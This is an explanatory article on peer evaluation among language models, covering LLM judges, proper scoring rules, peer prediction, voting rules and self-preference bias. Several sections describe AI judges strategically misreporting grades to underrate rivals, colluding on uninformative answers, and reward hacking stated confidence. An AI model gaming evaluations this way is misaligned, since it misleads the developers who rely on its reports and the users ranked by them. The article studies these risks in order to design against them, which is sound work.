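# Peer evaluation among language models and the mechanisms for making it honest

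## What is peer evaluation among language models, and what would make it honest?

In peer evaluation among language models, each model answers a set of questions and then grades the other models' answers. This builds on the wider practice of using an LLM judge, a large language model asked to score, rank or comment on an answer. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish four forms of verdict: a score (often from 1 to 10), a yes-or-no answer to a question about a text, a choice between two answers, and a choice from several options. Developers turned to LLM judges because human experts are expensive and not always consistent, while older automatic metrics mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text and so do badly on tasks like storytelling.

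A single judge's preferences affect every grade it gives, which is one reason to use many judges. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models judge one another in January 2026. Each model wrote 35 questions, 420 in all, on facts, reasoning, current events, creative writing and practical how-to. Every model answered every question, then scored the answers from 1 to 10 under a rubric that put correctness first. In the main condition, the researchers hid the models' names and shuffled the answers. They ranked the models by average score and excluded self-ratings, so eleven scores counted for each answer in this condition, 55,440 in all.

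None of the 420 questions came with ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer, so there was no answer key to help distinguish bad grades from good ones. Margalit and colleagues point out that models can share errors, training data or preferences, so agreement among graders is evidence of reliability but not of correctness.

Even when self-ratings are left out, a model can also improve its rank by underrating its rivals. Suppose a model averages 7.9 and a rival averages 8.0. If the model is one of the rival's eleven judges and marks the rival two points lower in every rating, the rival's average falls by 2/11, or about 0.18, and the model moves ahead. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they had no reason to think that their models did this, since nobody had trained or told the models to win.

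### Error, bias and strategic misreporting

A judge that gives 9 out of 10 to an answer with a wrong date may have overlooked the date, and might have caught it on another run. Random errors like this average out over many judges if the judges make them independently.

The grade may also reflect a bias, a distortion that pushes verdicts in a predictable direction regardless of what the judge stands to gain. Some judges are harsh with everyone. Many show self-preference, rating their own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Averaging grades does not remove a bias that all the judges share. The usual remedies are instead to hide the models' names, shuffle the order of their outputs, and adjust for each judge's severity.

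In strategic misreporting, the judge detected the wrong date but gave the answer a 9 anyway, because a 9 leads to a better outcome for it than an accurate grade would. Bias and strategy can produce identical grades, but an evaluator can tell them apart by changing the stakes while keeping the answer the same, since only a strategic grade will change. For example, a judge that marks its own answers up when nothing depends on the marks is biased. If the gap appears only when the ranking decides which model a company will deploy, bias does not explain the gap. Margalit and colleagues state that they studied bias, not strategy.

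A reward for honesty gets the designer the judge's real opinion, but it doesn't make that opinion correct. For example, a judge that believes longer answers are better and reports that belief is honest but wrong.

### What counts as an incentive for a model

Economists developed most of the theory of honest reporting for people who are paid for their reports. A language model receives no money, so some other incentive has to replace the payment.

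The most direct substitute is a training reward. The developer scores each report and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring reports more likely. Researchers already train stated confidence this way. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that giving a model a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one encourages it to guess when it is unsure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) addresses this by having the model state a confidence alongside its answer and basing part of the reward on how well that confidence fits the outcome.

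An incentive can also come from the prompt. Someone describes the scoring scheme to the model, or tells it to finish first, and the model reasons about which report would serve that goal. The guarantee in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) concerns both models that train on the score and models that reason, when answering, about how to maximise it.

Selection among models is a looser kind of incentive. A developer keeps the version that scores well and discards the rest, so no model has to represent the score or aim at it. After enough rounds, the remaining models are the ones whose grading habits scored well.

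The theorems assume little about a model's inner life, only that each participant submits the report with the highest expected score given what it has seen. Training approaches this condition if it runs long enough and tries enough alternatives, so Qiu and colleagues claim only that honest policies are locally optimal, meaning that small departures from them do not raise the expected score. Prompting meets the condition only if the model understands the scheme and acts on that understanding. Selection meets it slowly, if at all, because it can only choose among habits that some model already has. The theorems guarantee nothing for a model under none of these pressures. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that theory alone gives reason to expect their method to work only with models trained on its reward, and that experiments must determine whether it works with others.

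All three routes can create the wrong incentive as easily as the right one. A developer who trains models on their rank in a peer tournament rewards them for marking down their rivals, even if unintentionally.

### Signals, reports and equilibrium

The theory separates an evaluator's signal, its private judgment of an answer, from its report, the judgment it submits. An evaluator is honest if the two are the same. Qiu and colleagues represent a deceptive evaluator as one that transforms its signal before reporting it, for instance by swapping "good" and "bad".

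Most of the theory then assumes a common prior, meaning that all participants start with the same probabilities for what everyone might see. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on the same answers. Before looking, both believe that each will privately conclude "yes" half the time and that their conclusions will match 80% of the time. A judge who concludes "yes" can then infer an 80% probability that the other did too. Without these shared beliefs, a judge's best report would depend on its private theory of the other judge. Qiu and colleagues call this strong assumption the biggest barrier to practical use, because different models may learn from different data.

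Now pay each judge one point whenever the two reports match. If the second judge is honest, the first earns 0.8 points on average by being honest too, 0.5 by always saying "yes", and 0.2 by reversing its signal. Honesty is its best choice, and the same holds the other way round. A set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone is an equilibrium, so mutual honesty is an equilibrium here. (Where participants hold private signals, as in this case, the full name is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.)

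Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If the second judge always says "yes", the first earns a full point every time by doing the same, compared with 0.5 for honesty. In this uninformative equilibrium, both judges score higher than they would if both were honest, but their reports are worthless.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice, given stated assumptions about the others. This can be a weak guarantee, since even rewarding agreement is incentive compatible if we assume everyone else is honest. A stronger guarantee adds that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward than the honest one. The theorem that Qiu and colleagues adopt from earlier work has this stronger form.

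### Paying for a probability

Paying judges for honesty is simpler when the truth is eventually known, because a judge's payment can then depend on the facts instead of on other judges' reports. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that an answer is correct, and someone will later check it. The designer needs a payment rule that gives the judge a reason to report "70%".

Scoring a judge by the probability it gave to the actual outcome rewards exaggerated confidence. Under this rule, a judge that reports a probability q that an answer is correct scores q if the answer is correct and 1 − q if it is not. If the judge's actual confidence is 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 when it reports 70%, but 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 when it reports 100%.

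The quadratic rule gives a score of 1 minus the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). The judge's expected score is now 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 if it reports 70%, and still 0.70 if it reports 100%. The table gives some other reports by the same judge.

| Stated confidence | Expected linear payment | Expected quadratic payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
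| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the linear payment, each further step of confidence brings a gain with probability 0.7 and an equal loss with probability 0.3, so the judge should report 100%. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, write the same payment as a penalty and show that the best report is always 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to the true belief. Under the quadratic payment, each further step adds a larger loss if the judge is wrong and a smaller gain if it is right. For this judge, the expected gain and loss from a further step balance at exactly 70%.

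A rule under which stating one's true belief gives the highest expected payment is a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper if every other statement gives less. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, count the quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, among the strictly proper ones. Another is the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is much harsher on false certainty: a judge that says 100% and turns out wrong suffers an infinite penalty. Paying one point whenever the judge leans the right way is proper but not strictly so, because a judge that is 70% sure does equally well by saying 51% or 99%. (Readers who go to the literature should check the sign. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation*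 (2025) most recent work treats them as losses to minimise.)

A proper scoring rule may fail to keep a model honest if the model can gain elsewhere by misreporting. Under the quadratic rule, misreporting lowers the expected reward by the square of the distance between the stated and the true probability. When the true probability is 70%, a model loses 0.16 by saying 30% but only 0.01 by saying 60%. If underrating a rival benefits the model even slightly in some other way, such as by raising its own rank, a small understatement will gain it more than it loses. The designer can multiply the whole reward by a constant, which keeps the rule proper and increases the loss from every lie, but choosing a large enough constant requires knowing roughly how large the outside gain is.

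Adding a bonus to a judge's reward can also encourage exaggeration. A fixed bonus for a correct answer is harmless when the judge is evaluating somebody else's work, because the bonus does not depend on what the judge states. But suppose the designer adds a bonus of q, the judge's stated probability, whenever the answer is correct, perhaps to encourage confident verdicts. The judge from the table now expects 1.28 for saying 70% and 1.40 for saying 100%, so it again has a reason to exaggerate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) considers rewards in which the bonus for correctness varies with stated confidence, and reports what it terms confidence reward hacking on practical datasets.

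### Information when there is nothing to check against

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome to score reports against, and the tournament of twelve models has none. Peer prediction instead rewards a report for how well it helps predict another evaluator's report. Explaining why this could favour honesty requires a measure of how strongly two reports are related.

Mutual information is such a measure, defined as how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about the other, averaged over cases. The two judges in the earlier example give balanced yes-or-no verdicts and agree 80% of the time. An observer who hasn't seen the first judge's verdict has a 50–50 chance of predicting the second's, which is one bit of uncertainty, as with a fair coin. Seeing the first verdict changes the odds to 80–20 and lowers the uncertainty to about 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about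 0.28 bits. Perfect agreement would give 1 bit, so 80% agreement gives little more than a quarter as much information.

The calculation also works pair by pair. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) scores single responses by pointwise mutual information, which is the log-probability of one report given the other, minus the log-probability of the first report on its own. The score is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about +0.68 bits, when the two judges agree, and log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −1.32 bits, when they disagree. Weighted by 80% and 20%, the average is again 0.28 bits. This equals the observer's average gain under the logarithmic scoring rule from seeing the first verdict before predicting the second.

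Mutual information is linked to honesty by the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. It states that distorting a report without new information cannot increase the information the report carries about anything else. If the first judge reverses its verdict at random in one case out of ten, agreement falls from 80% to 74%, and the mutual information falls from 0.28 bits to about 0.17. If it says "yes" to everything, the mutual information is zero, however often the other judge also says "yes". Rewarding mutual information instead of matching verdicts therefore removes the incentive for blanket agreement.

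Misreporting cannot raise mutual information, but it doesn't always lower it. A judge that reverses every verdict agrees with its colleague only 20% of the time, yet an observer who knows about the reversal still learns 0.28 bits, the same as from honest verdicts. A payment based on mutual information alone would therefore be the same for this judge as for an honest one.

The phrase "without new information" also needs care, because the information two judges share may not be about quality. If both judges can see how long an answer is, and the first starts to let length affect its verdicts because it expects the second to do the same, their shared information may rise even though neither judges quality any better. Xu and colleagues call such regularities shortcuts, and rewrite all responses in a uniform style before scoring to remove some of them. The probabilities are also unknown for free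 text, so Xu and colleagues have a language model estimate them. Their guarantee therefore includes an error term for the gap between the estimate and the truth, and a noisier response can outscore a more informative one by up to that amount.

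## How do models grade one another, and do their rankings hold up?

Margalit and colleagues ran a tournament that followed the usual steps of peer evaluation. The models answered questions, the organisers hid the names and shuffled the answers, the models graded them, and the organisers averaged the grades, leaving out self-grades. Answers could be at most 200 words long, and all the models used the same web search service for questions on current events. Each judge received a question with all twelve answers at once. It gave each answer a grade, a reason of 8 to 20 words, and flags such as "evasive" where they applied.

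A judge may still recognise its own writing by its style after the names are removed. The judges also had no web access and did not see the search results behind the answers, so they had to grade answers about recent events from memory. The number of calls is another limit. Twelve judges and 420 questions take 5,040 calls per round, and if every new model adds its own questions, the number of calls grows with the square of the number of models.

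Other studies keep this outline but change the form of the verdicts and how the organisers combine them. The organisers can give some judges more weight or apply a voting rule instead of taking a plain average.

### The peer-review evaluators of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, researchers who ranked chat models automatically mostly asked GPT-4, then the strongest model, which of two answers was better, even though GPT-4 was often one of the models being ranked. *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) instead had several models judge one another's answers to 80 open-ended questions, comparing two answers at a time.

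The peer ranking gave more weight to judges that did better as contestants, on the assumption that a model that answers well also judges well. All judges start with equal weight. The procedure computes each model's win rate, rescales the win rates so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1, and divides them by their total so that the weights add to 1. It then recomputes the win rates with the new weights, and repeats until they stop changing. The win rates settled at 0.802 for GPT-4, 0.685 for Claude, 0.376 for Vicuna, 0.346 for GPT-3.5 and 0.290 for PaLM-2. By this formula, GPT-4 ends up with 48.8% of the vote and Claude with 37.7%, so two of the five models largely decide the ranking.

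The weighted panel agreed with human preferences on 67.3% of comparisons, against 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. As sole judge, GPT-4 overrated itself, with a win rate of 0.856 compared with 0.822 from human raters. The panel gave it 0.802, which was closer to the human figure. Li and colleagues counted each model's votes for itself and reported that removing them made the results worse.

*PRE* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption about good contestants with a qualifying test. Eleven candidate models judged answers that humans had already compared, and the models that matched the human preference more than 60% of the time became reviewers. Each reviewer's vote had weight log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often it matched the human preference. The weight is about 0.41 at 60% agreement and about 1.10 at 75%, so the better reviewer's vote counts almost three times as much.

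The panel improved on GPT-4 alone more when reviewers scored single answers than when they compared two. With scores from 1 to 5, the panel agreed with humans 73.3% of the time on summaries of news articles, compared with 69.6% for GPT-4, and 69.4% of the time on open-ended questions, compared with 63.3%. When reviewers chose the better of two answers, the panel's agreement was only slightly higher than GPT-4's, at 74.4% compared with 73.7% on summaries and 78.4% compared with 78.2% on questions.

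The exam mattered too, since performance fell noticeably when Chu and colleagues admitted every candidate and weighted them all equally. The method therefore depends on some human labels, although far fewer than grading everything by hand would take. In *Auto-PRE*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) tried to do without human labels by choosing reviewers for their consistency, self-confidence and pertinence.

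### Twelve models and 420 questions

In Margalit and colleagues' tournament, the models had equal votes and also wrote the questions. Three of the six authors work at the company Caura.ai and three at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. None of the twelve models is Caura's. The code repository is named PeerRank.

The researchers ran the judging under three conditions. In one, judges saw the models' names and a shuffled list of answers. In another, the names were hidden but the answers always came in the same order. The main condition hid the names and shuffled the answers. Each condition called for 55,440 grades, but the researchers must have collected somewhat fewer in the main one, because only 257 of the questions had a full set of scores.

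#### Do the scores track correctness?

The models' own questions had no answer key, so Margalit and colleagues repeated the main condition on two public benchmarks that have one. These were 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 611 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They compared each model's average peer score with its accuracy using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.904 on TruthfulQA and 0.873 on GSM8K. The scores that models gave their own answers correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at 0.538 on TruthfulQA.

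These correlations are strong, but each is based on only twelve models. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval on TruthfulQA is roughly 0.69 to 0.97 for the peer scores and −0.05 to 0.85 for the self-scores. On GSM8K, most models scored near the top, which makes the correlation harder to interpret. Both benchmarks are also old enough that their answers may have been in the judges' training data. A judge that has memorized the answers can grade by comparing responses with them, which it can't do for the tournament's own questions.

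The comparison with self-scores is not entirely fair, because the gap between 0.904 and 0.538 mixes self-preference with differences in how severely models grade and with the benefit of averaging. A peer score averages eleven judges, whose individual errors partly cancel, and almost the same panel grades every model. Each self-score comes from a single judge, a different one for each model. If one model grades generously and another harshly, their self-scores will differ even when their answers are equally good.

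High correlations between averages can also hide considerable error in individual grades. One author graded answers to the tournament's own questions by hand, and 540 of these ratings had a correlation of 0.520 with the peers' average grades. A narrow range of grades may have lowered the correlation, since about 90% of the answers the author could assess earned at least 7 out of 10. With only one human grader, who was also an author, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from the models' errors. Still, the evidence for using peer grades to rank models is clearly stronger than the evidence for trusting the grade on a particular answer.

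#### Names, positions and harsh judges

Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, though for several the gap was near zero or negative. The gap also reflects how harshly each model grades, so finding the causes of self-preference requires separate experiments. Showing the models' names instead of hiding them raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

When the order was fixed, the model in first place scored 0.39 points higher than it did in the main condition. The largest drop among the later places was 0.16 points. But each model always occupied the same place, so the 0.39 points may partly reflect how judges score that particular model's answers when they come first. Isolating the effect of position would require rotating every model through every place. On average, models scored only 0.039 points higher on their own questions than on other models' questions,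 though Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.41 points on its own questions and Grok 4.1 Fast lost 0.47.

The judges agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.609 between their scores across the 66 possible pairs. Higher-ranked models tended to give lower grades (r = −0.685). Part of this pattern is arithmetic, and Margalit and colleagues warn against concluding from it that better models are stricter judges. Models don't grade their own answers, so the top model never grades the best set and the bottom model never grades the worst. Even if all twelve judges agreed exactly on the grade for every answer, the correlation between a model's rank and the grades it gave would be −1.

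A harsh judge can distort a ranking in the same way as deliberate underrating, because it lowers every average except its own. The researchers corrected for this in two ways, by rescaling each judge's scores to a common mean and spread, and by estimating each judge's severity. Neither correction changed the order of the top five, and no model moved more than two places.

Changing the method of aggregation had a larger effect. The researchers also computed Elo ratings, a system from chess that raises a player's rating after a win and lowers it after a loss, with bigger changes for surprising results. They treated any two answers that the same judge had scored on the same question as a match. The Spearman correlation between the Elo ranking and the ranking by average score was 0.755, where 1 means an identical order. Some of the difference arose because Elo ratings depend on the order in which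 matches enter the calculation, and because 35% of these matches were ties. Still, a model's exact place depended partly on how the researchers combined the scores.

#### The questions the models wrote

The models often wrote the same questions. Six of them independently submitted the puzzle about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes, and five asked for the capital of Australia. After merging copies and paraphrases, Margalit and colleagues counted 346 distinct tasks among the 420 questions. Repetition was highest in reasoning, at 38%, and lowest in creative writing, at 2%. The repeated questions gave extra weight to familiar puzzles and made the ranking look more certain than it was, because the confidence intervals treat every question as separate evidence.

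Of the 77 questions labelled as current events, only 35 had a definite answer that depended on live information. Others concerned events from 2023 and 2024, or asked for any recent development in some field. Copying from benchmarks was rare. A comparison with three public benchmarks found one identical question and four loose matches.

### Putting rankings to a vote

Averaging scores treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, and is based on the assumption that all judges use the scale in the same way. Having each judge rank the answers avoids both problems, but the rankings must then be combined into one, for which voting theory offers many rules.

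The Borda count gives each answer points for its place in each judge's ranking. With three answers, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place none, and the answers are ranked by their total points. The Kemeny–Young rule considers every possible final order, counts how often a judge ranked two answers the opposite way, and chooses the order with the fewest such disagreements.

Suppose seven judges rank three answers, A, B and C, from best to worst. Three judges rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. These majorities form a cycle, so any final order must contradict at least one of them.

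| Final order | Disagreements over A and B | Over B and C | Over A and C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |

Kemeny–Young therefore picks A, B, C, with 8 disagreements. This order goes against the narrowest majority, the four judges who put C above A, and agrees with the two clear ones. Borda gives the same order, with 8 points for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, though the two rules can disagree on other votes. Kemeny–Young takes much more computation as the list grows, because three answers have 6 possible orders, six have 720, and twelve have about 479 million.

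Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, tested such rules on six models from 2024, three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models. For every question, each model ranked all six anonymous answers, including its own, with no ties allowed. (Their own worked example of Kemeny–Young contains a slip. For the votes A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B, they give B, A, C as the winner, with 4 disagreements, although A, B, C has only 3.)

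The researchers used Chatbot Arena as a reference. On this website, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a leaderboard ranks the models by these votes. The researchers measured agreement by the Pearson correlation and by Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives averages over single questions for a set of general questions that GPT-4 wrote.

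| Source of the ranking | Mean Pearson | Mean Kendall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Kendall rule | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Instant-runoff | −0.151 | −0.237 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) alone | 0.313 | 0.261 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) alone | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku alone | 0.024 | 0.092 |

Copeland's rule ranks models by how many head-to-head contests they win. Dodgson's rule counts how many swaps of adjacent models in the judges' lists a model would need to win all its contests. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the model with the fewest first places. It may have performed poorly because the six judges were also the six candidates, so self-preference alone could give every model one first place, leaving little basis for choosing which to remove.

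Gao and colleagues conclude that Kemeny–Young works best overall. It leads on the Pearson measure, but Dodgson's rule does slightly better on Kendall's. In a second set of figures for the same questions, in their appendix, Dodgson's rule also leads on Pearson, at 0.452 to 0.436. These gaps are too small to be strong evidence for either rule. The Kendall rule should give the same results as Kemeny–Young when every judge submits a complete ranking, but the two are 0.022 apart on Pearson in the table, presumably because of ties or missing ranks.

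On most of the ten question sets, Kemeny–Young voting beat the best single judge, but only by 0.01 to 0.07 in mean Pearson correlation. On CEval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o did better alone, scoring 0.376 to Kemeny–Young's 0.365. The better argument for voting is that nobody has to know in advance which judge is best. A developer who used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the only judge of the general questions would have got a ranking almost unrelated to the leaderboard.

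For single questions, all these correlations are low. A mean Kendall correlation of 0.362 means that the rankings agreed with the leaderboard on about 10 of the 15 pairs of models, compared with 7.5 expected by chance. The correlations also vary widely. On a quarter of the general questions, the Pearson correlation for Kemeny–Young was −0.214 or lower, so the vote tended to reverse the leaderboard's order. The judges were not necessarily wrong, because the leaderboard ranks models by their overall record and contains no human verdict on these particular answers. A model that people usually prefer will sometimes write the worst of the six answers, and a perfect panel would then disagree with the leaderboard.

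Averaged over a whole question set, the rankings came much closer to the leaderboard. The Pearson correlation for Kemeny–Young was 0.941 on GSM8K, 0.914 on creative writing and 0.714 on CEval. The rankings put 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as the leaderboard on GSM8K and creative writing, and 11 of 15 on CEval. Peer rankings also tracked the leaderboard better than plain accuracy did on three of the four sets with both figures. The exception was MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where the correlation was 0.932 for accuracy and 0.919 for peer ranking. With only six models, one swapped pair can change these figures noticeably.

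### Should a model's vote for itself count?

The studies disagree on whether a model's grades of itself should count. Margalit and colleagues leave self-grades out, while Li and colleagues got worse results without them. Gao and colleagues ran the vote with and without them. Most of their models ranked themselves higher than their peers did. On the general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked itself at 3.0 on average, while its peers ranked it at 3.9. Yet under Kemeny–Young its average place hardly changed, from 3.98 with its own vote to 4.02 without it. Removing the self-vote made more difference for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose average place slipped from 2.40 to 2.71. Agreement with the leaderboard was about the same either way, but slightly better with self-votes included.

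A self-vote is biased, but it still carries some information about the other models, and one vote among several has a limited effect on the ranking. This applies to models that have not been trained to win. A model trained to win could use its own vote to rank itself first every time, and dropping that vote would not stop it from ranking its rivals lower.

None of the methods covered so far gives a judge any incentive to avoid this. Gao and colleagues call their framework game-theoretic, but the rules they test come from voting theory. They take each judge's ranking as given and explicitly leave incentive design for future work. The judge receives no reward. The exam in PRE comes closest to a check on honesty, since reviewers that depart from human preferences are given less weight, but a reviewer could pass the exam honestly and bias its verdicts afterwards.

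If developers begin to train or prompt models to climb peer-evaluation leaderboards, Margalit and colleagues suggest two remedies: peer prediction and impartial mechanisms, under which a model's votes cannot affect whether it is selected.

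## Which biases distort the verdicts of LLM judges?

A judge that recognises its own style may favour its own answers even when the names are hidden. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on summaries. They fine-tuned models on a small number of examples and varied the task that the examples taught. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. They described this as initial evidence that models prefer their own writing because they recognise it.

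A judge could also favour its own writing without recognising it. Some studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) connect self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model, so a judge that favours low-perplexity text will favour its own answers and those of any model that writes similarly. If this explains self-preference, leaving out self-grades gives only partial protection, because a judge may still favour models from the same developer.

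### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

An LLM judge may usually pick its own answers because they are better. If a model writes the better of two answers 70% of the time, a perfect judge would pick that model's answer 70% of the time. To find undeserved self-preference, researchers have to hold answer quality fixed, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses gold judgments as a proxy for an answer's true quality. Its DBG score is the grade a judge gives its own answer minus the gold grade. A judge that gives its own answers an 8 has a DBG score of zero if the gold grade is also 8, however low it marks its rivals. The score is 1 for a judge that grades every answer one point above the gold grade, even though that judge doesn't favour itself.

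Differences in severity also complicate comparisons between judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, the judge Terra, a GPT model, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A strict judge can produce both results by scoring its rivals' answers even more harshly. The 93.7% figure doesn't prove bias, however, because Terra's answers ranked second overall.

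The study's main measure compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, and the gap was largest for the two GPT judges. Even an unbiased judge can show a small gap, because rivals that rank their own answers too high push its answer down the list.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests for self-preference using questions the judge got wrong. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time. The questions were evidently hard for this judge, so any model's wrong answers might have fooled it. The study therefore replaces the judge's answers with wrong answers from a model of similar ability and counts the votes again. If the judge now picks the wrong answer 55% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

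Self-preference can disappear when quality is held fixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated selections that they and other models had made, and the raw ratings favoured the judges' own selections. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best. Two other judges gave inflated ratings and barely separated good selections from bad. After the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded these two, the only remaining effect was that judges rated their own selections lower on originality. An analysis of all ten judges, which let the size of the effect differ between them, also found no significant self-preference on average. But the judges differed considerably, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one.

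### Résumés by people and by models

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found much larger effects when models compared their own writing with human writing. They started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. For each one, a model read the résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then saw the two summaries in random order and chose the stronger candidate. The study tested nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B.

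Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 percentage points. The larger models still favoured their own by 67 to 82 points after the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the text, such as length, tone, pronoun use and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The gap was 28 points for Mistral-7B and about 12 for Llama 3.2-3B, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, had none. These figures are the rate at which a model picks its own summary minus the rate at which it picks the other, so GPT-4o, at 82 points, chose its own about 91% of the time.

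Much of the difference in quality probably remains after this adjustment, because word and pronoun counts don't measure how well a summary reads, and some of the human summaries don't read well. As a further check, 18 people compared pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models in this part of the study consistently chose their own summaries, even where people had preferred the human version.

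Much of this may be a preference for machine-written prose in general. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the adjusted gaps were far smaller. DeepSeek-V3 favoured itself by 15.5 points over Llama 3.3-70B and by 12 over GPT-4o. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference either way. When human verdicts were used to measure quality, none of the three significantly favoured itself over another model. That test was weak because each person judged only 30 pairs. For example, the estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 12.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −21.9 to 47.3. The abstract's claim that models consistently prefer their own résumés to other models' is therefore too strong.

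Whether a judge favours its own writing or machine writing in general makes little difference to job seekers. Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, with the judge picking four of ten résumés, five written by people and five by the judge's own model. Candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely than those with human-written résumés to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Each pair of résumés described the same person, so qualifications were equal, but the writing may not have been equally good.

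The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they took the majority vote of the judge and two small Llama models. The table gives the adjusted gap in percentage points. For comparison, the last row shows the calculated result if two coin tosses replaced the small models.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
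| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore authorship | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| Majority vote with two coin tosses | 41 | 40 | 36 |

If two of the panel's three votes were coin tosses, they would disagree half the time and leave the decision to the remaining judge. The other half of the time they would agree and decide the outcome at random. This would halve any bias, even though coin tosses carry no information about quality. The small models reduced the bias by more than half, but random votes would have achieved most of that reduction. The smallest model may have shown no self-preference because it could hardly tell good summaries from bad. The majority vote was less biased, but the figures don't show that the panel chose better summaries.

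### Judges favour models that make the same mistakes

Even a judge from outside the tournament may favour contestants whose mistakes resemble its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured this resemblance with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, an overlap of 82%. With 50% accuracy, the overlap is only 50%. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this by dividing the overlap beyond chance by the largest possible overlap beyond chance. CAPA has the same form:

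CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that models assign to all the options, not just their top choices. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same probability for two hypothetical independent models, each of which matches one real model's average probability on the correct option and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones.

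Suppose a judge and three contestants answer four-option questions, always with full confidence, and each is right 70% of the time. The judge has no answer key and approves any answer that matches its own. Chance agreement between any two of them is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 0.52.

| Contestant's mistakes | Error consistency | CAPA | Answers the judge approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same questions, same wrong answers as the judge | 1 | 1 | 100% |
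| Same questions, different wrong answers | 1 | 0.375 | 70% |
| Independent of the judge's | 0 | 0 | 52% |
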